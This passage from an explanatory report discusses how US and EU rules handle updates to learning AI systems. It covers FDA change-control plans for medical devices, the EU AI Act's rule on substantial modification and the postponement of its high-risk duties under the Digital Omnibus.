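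The 300 patients came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but it cannot show how either version performs with newer scanners or a changed mix of patients, which are the usual reasons for an update. A plan for a device subject to drift would need new test cases for each update.

Few makers use the option. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Eglovitch reported 5.4% for 2023 to 2025, and the published totals do not explain the gap. On either count, more than four in five devices had no plan.

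### The European rule on substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act addresses the same problem. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. It needs another after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and affects the system's compliance, or a change to its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

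This is more open to online learning on paper than American practice, since it explicitly covers systems that learn after sale, but in practice it gives makers less certainty. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the boundary of "substantial" remains unclear and that no European instrument yet provides an equivalent of the FDA's plan, which an official reviews and authorises along with the device. Medical devices must also satisfy the separate Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on changes.

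The rule can also move responsibility. Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. A hospital that retrained a purchased sepsis model on its own patients could therefore take on those duties. A medical product's behaviour can also change without any action by the hospital or the company that sold it, when a supplier retrains a general-purpose model inside the product.

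These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Kind of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
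| AI in products that already need outside assessment, including many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Khan and Saeed add that the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular requirements where the law on a product already gives equal protection. Both rows largely exclude cars, because the Act leaves them to the vehicle approval rules.

The Act's requirements apply to grid safety components earlier than to high-risk medical devices, but the check is lighter, because the maker of a grid component assesses its own system whereas an outside body examines the medical device. The category of safety component may also be narrower than it sounds. The Act's preamble describes a safety component of infrastructure as one that directly protects the infrastructure or people but that the system can function without. A shield that blocks dangerous switching commands seems to fit this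 description. The learned voltage controller fits less clearly, although its errors could do more harm.

Most high-risk systems in service before these dates are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives makers a reason to avoid significantly changing an ageing model, even if the patients or the grid have changed since it was trained.
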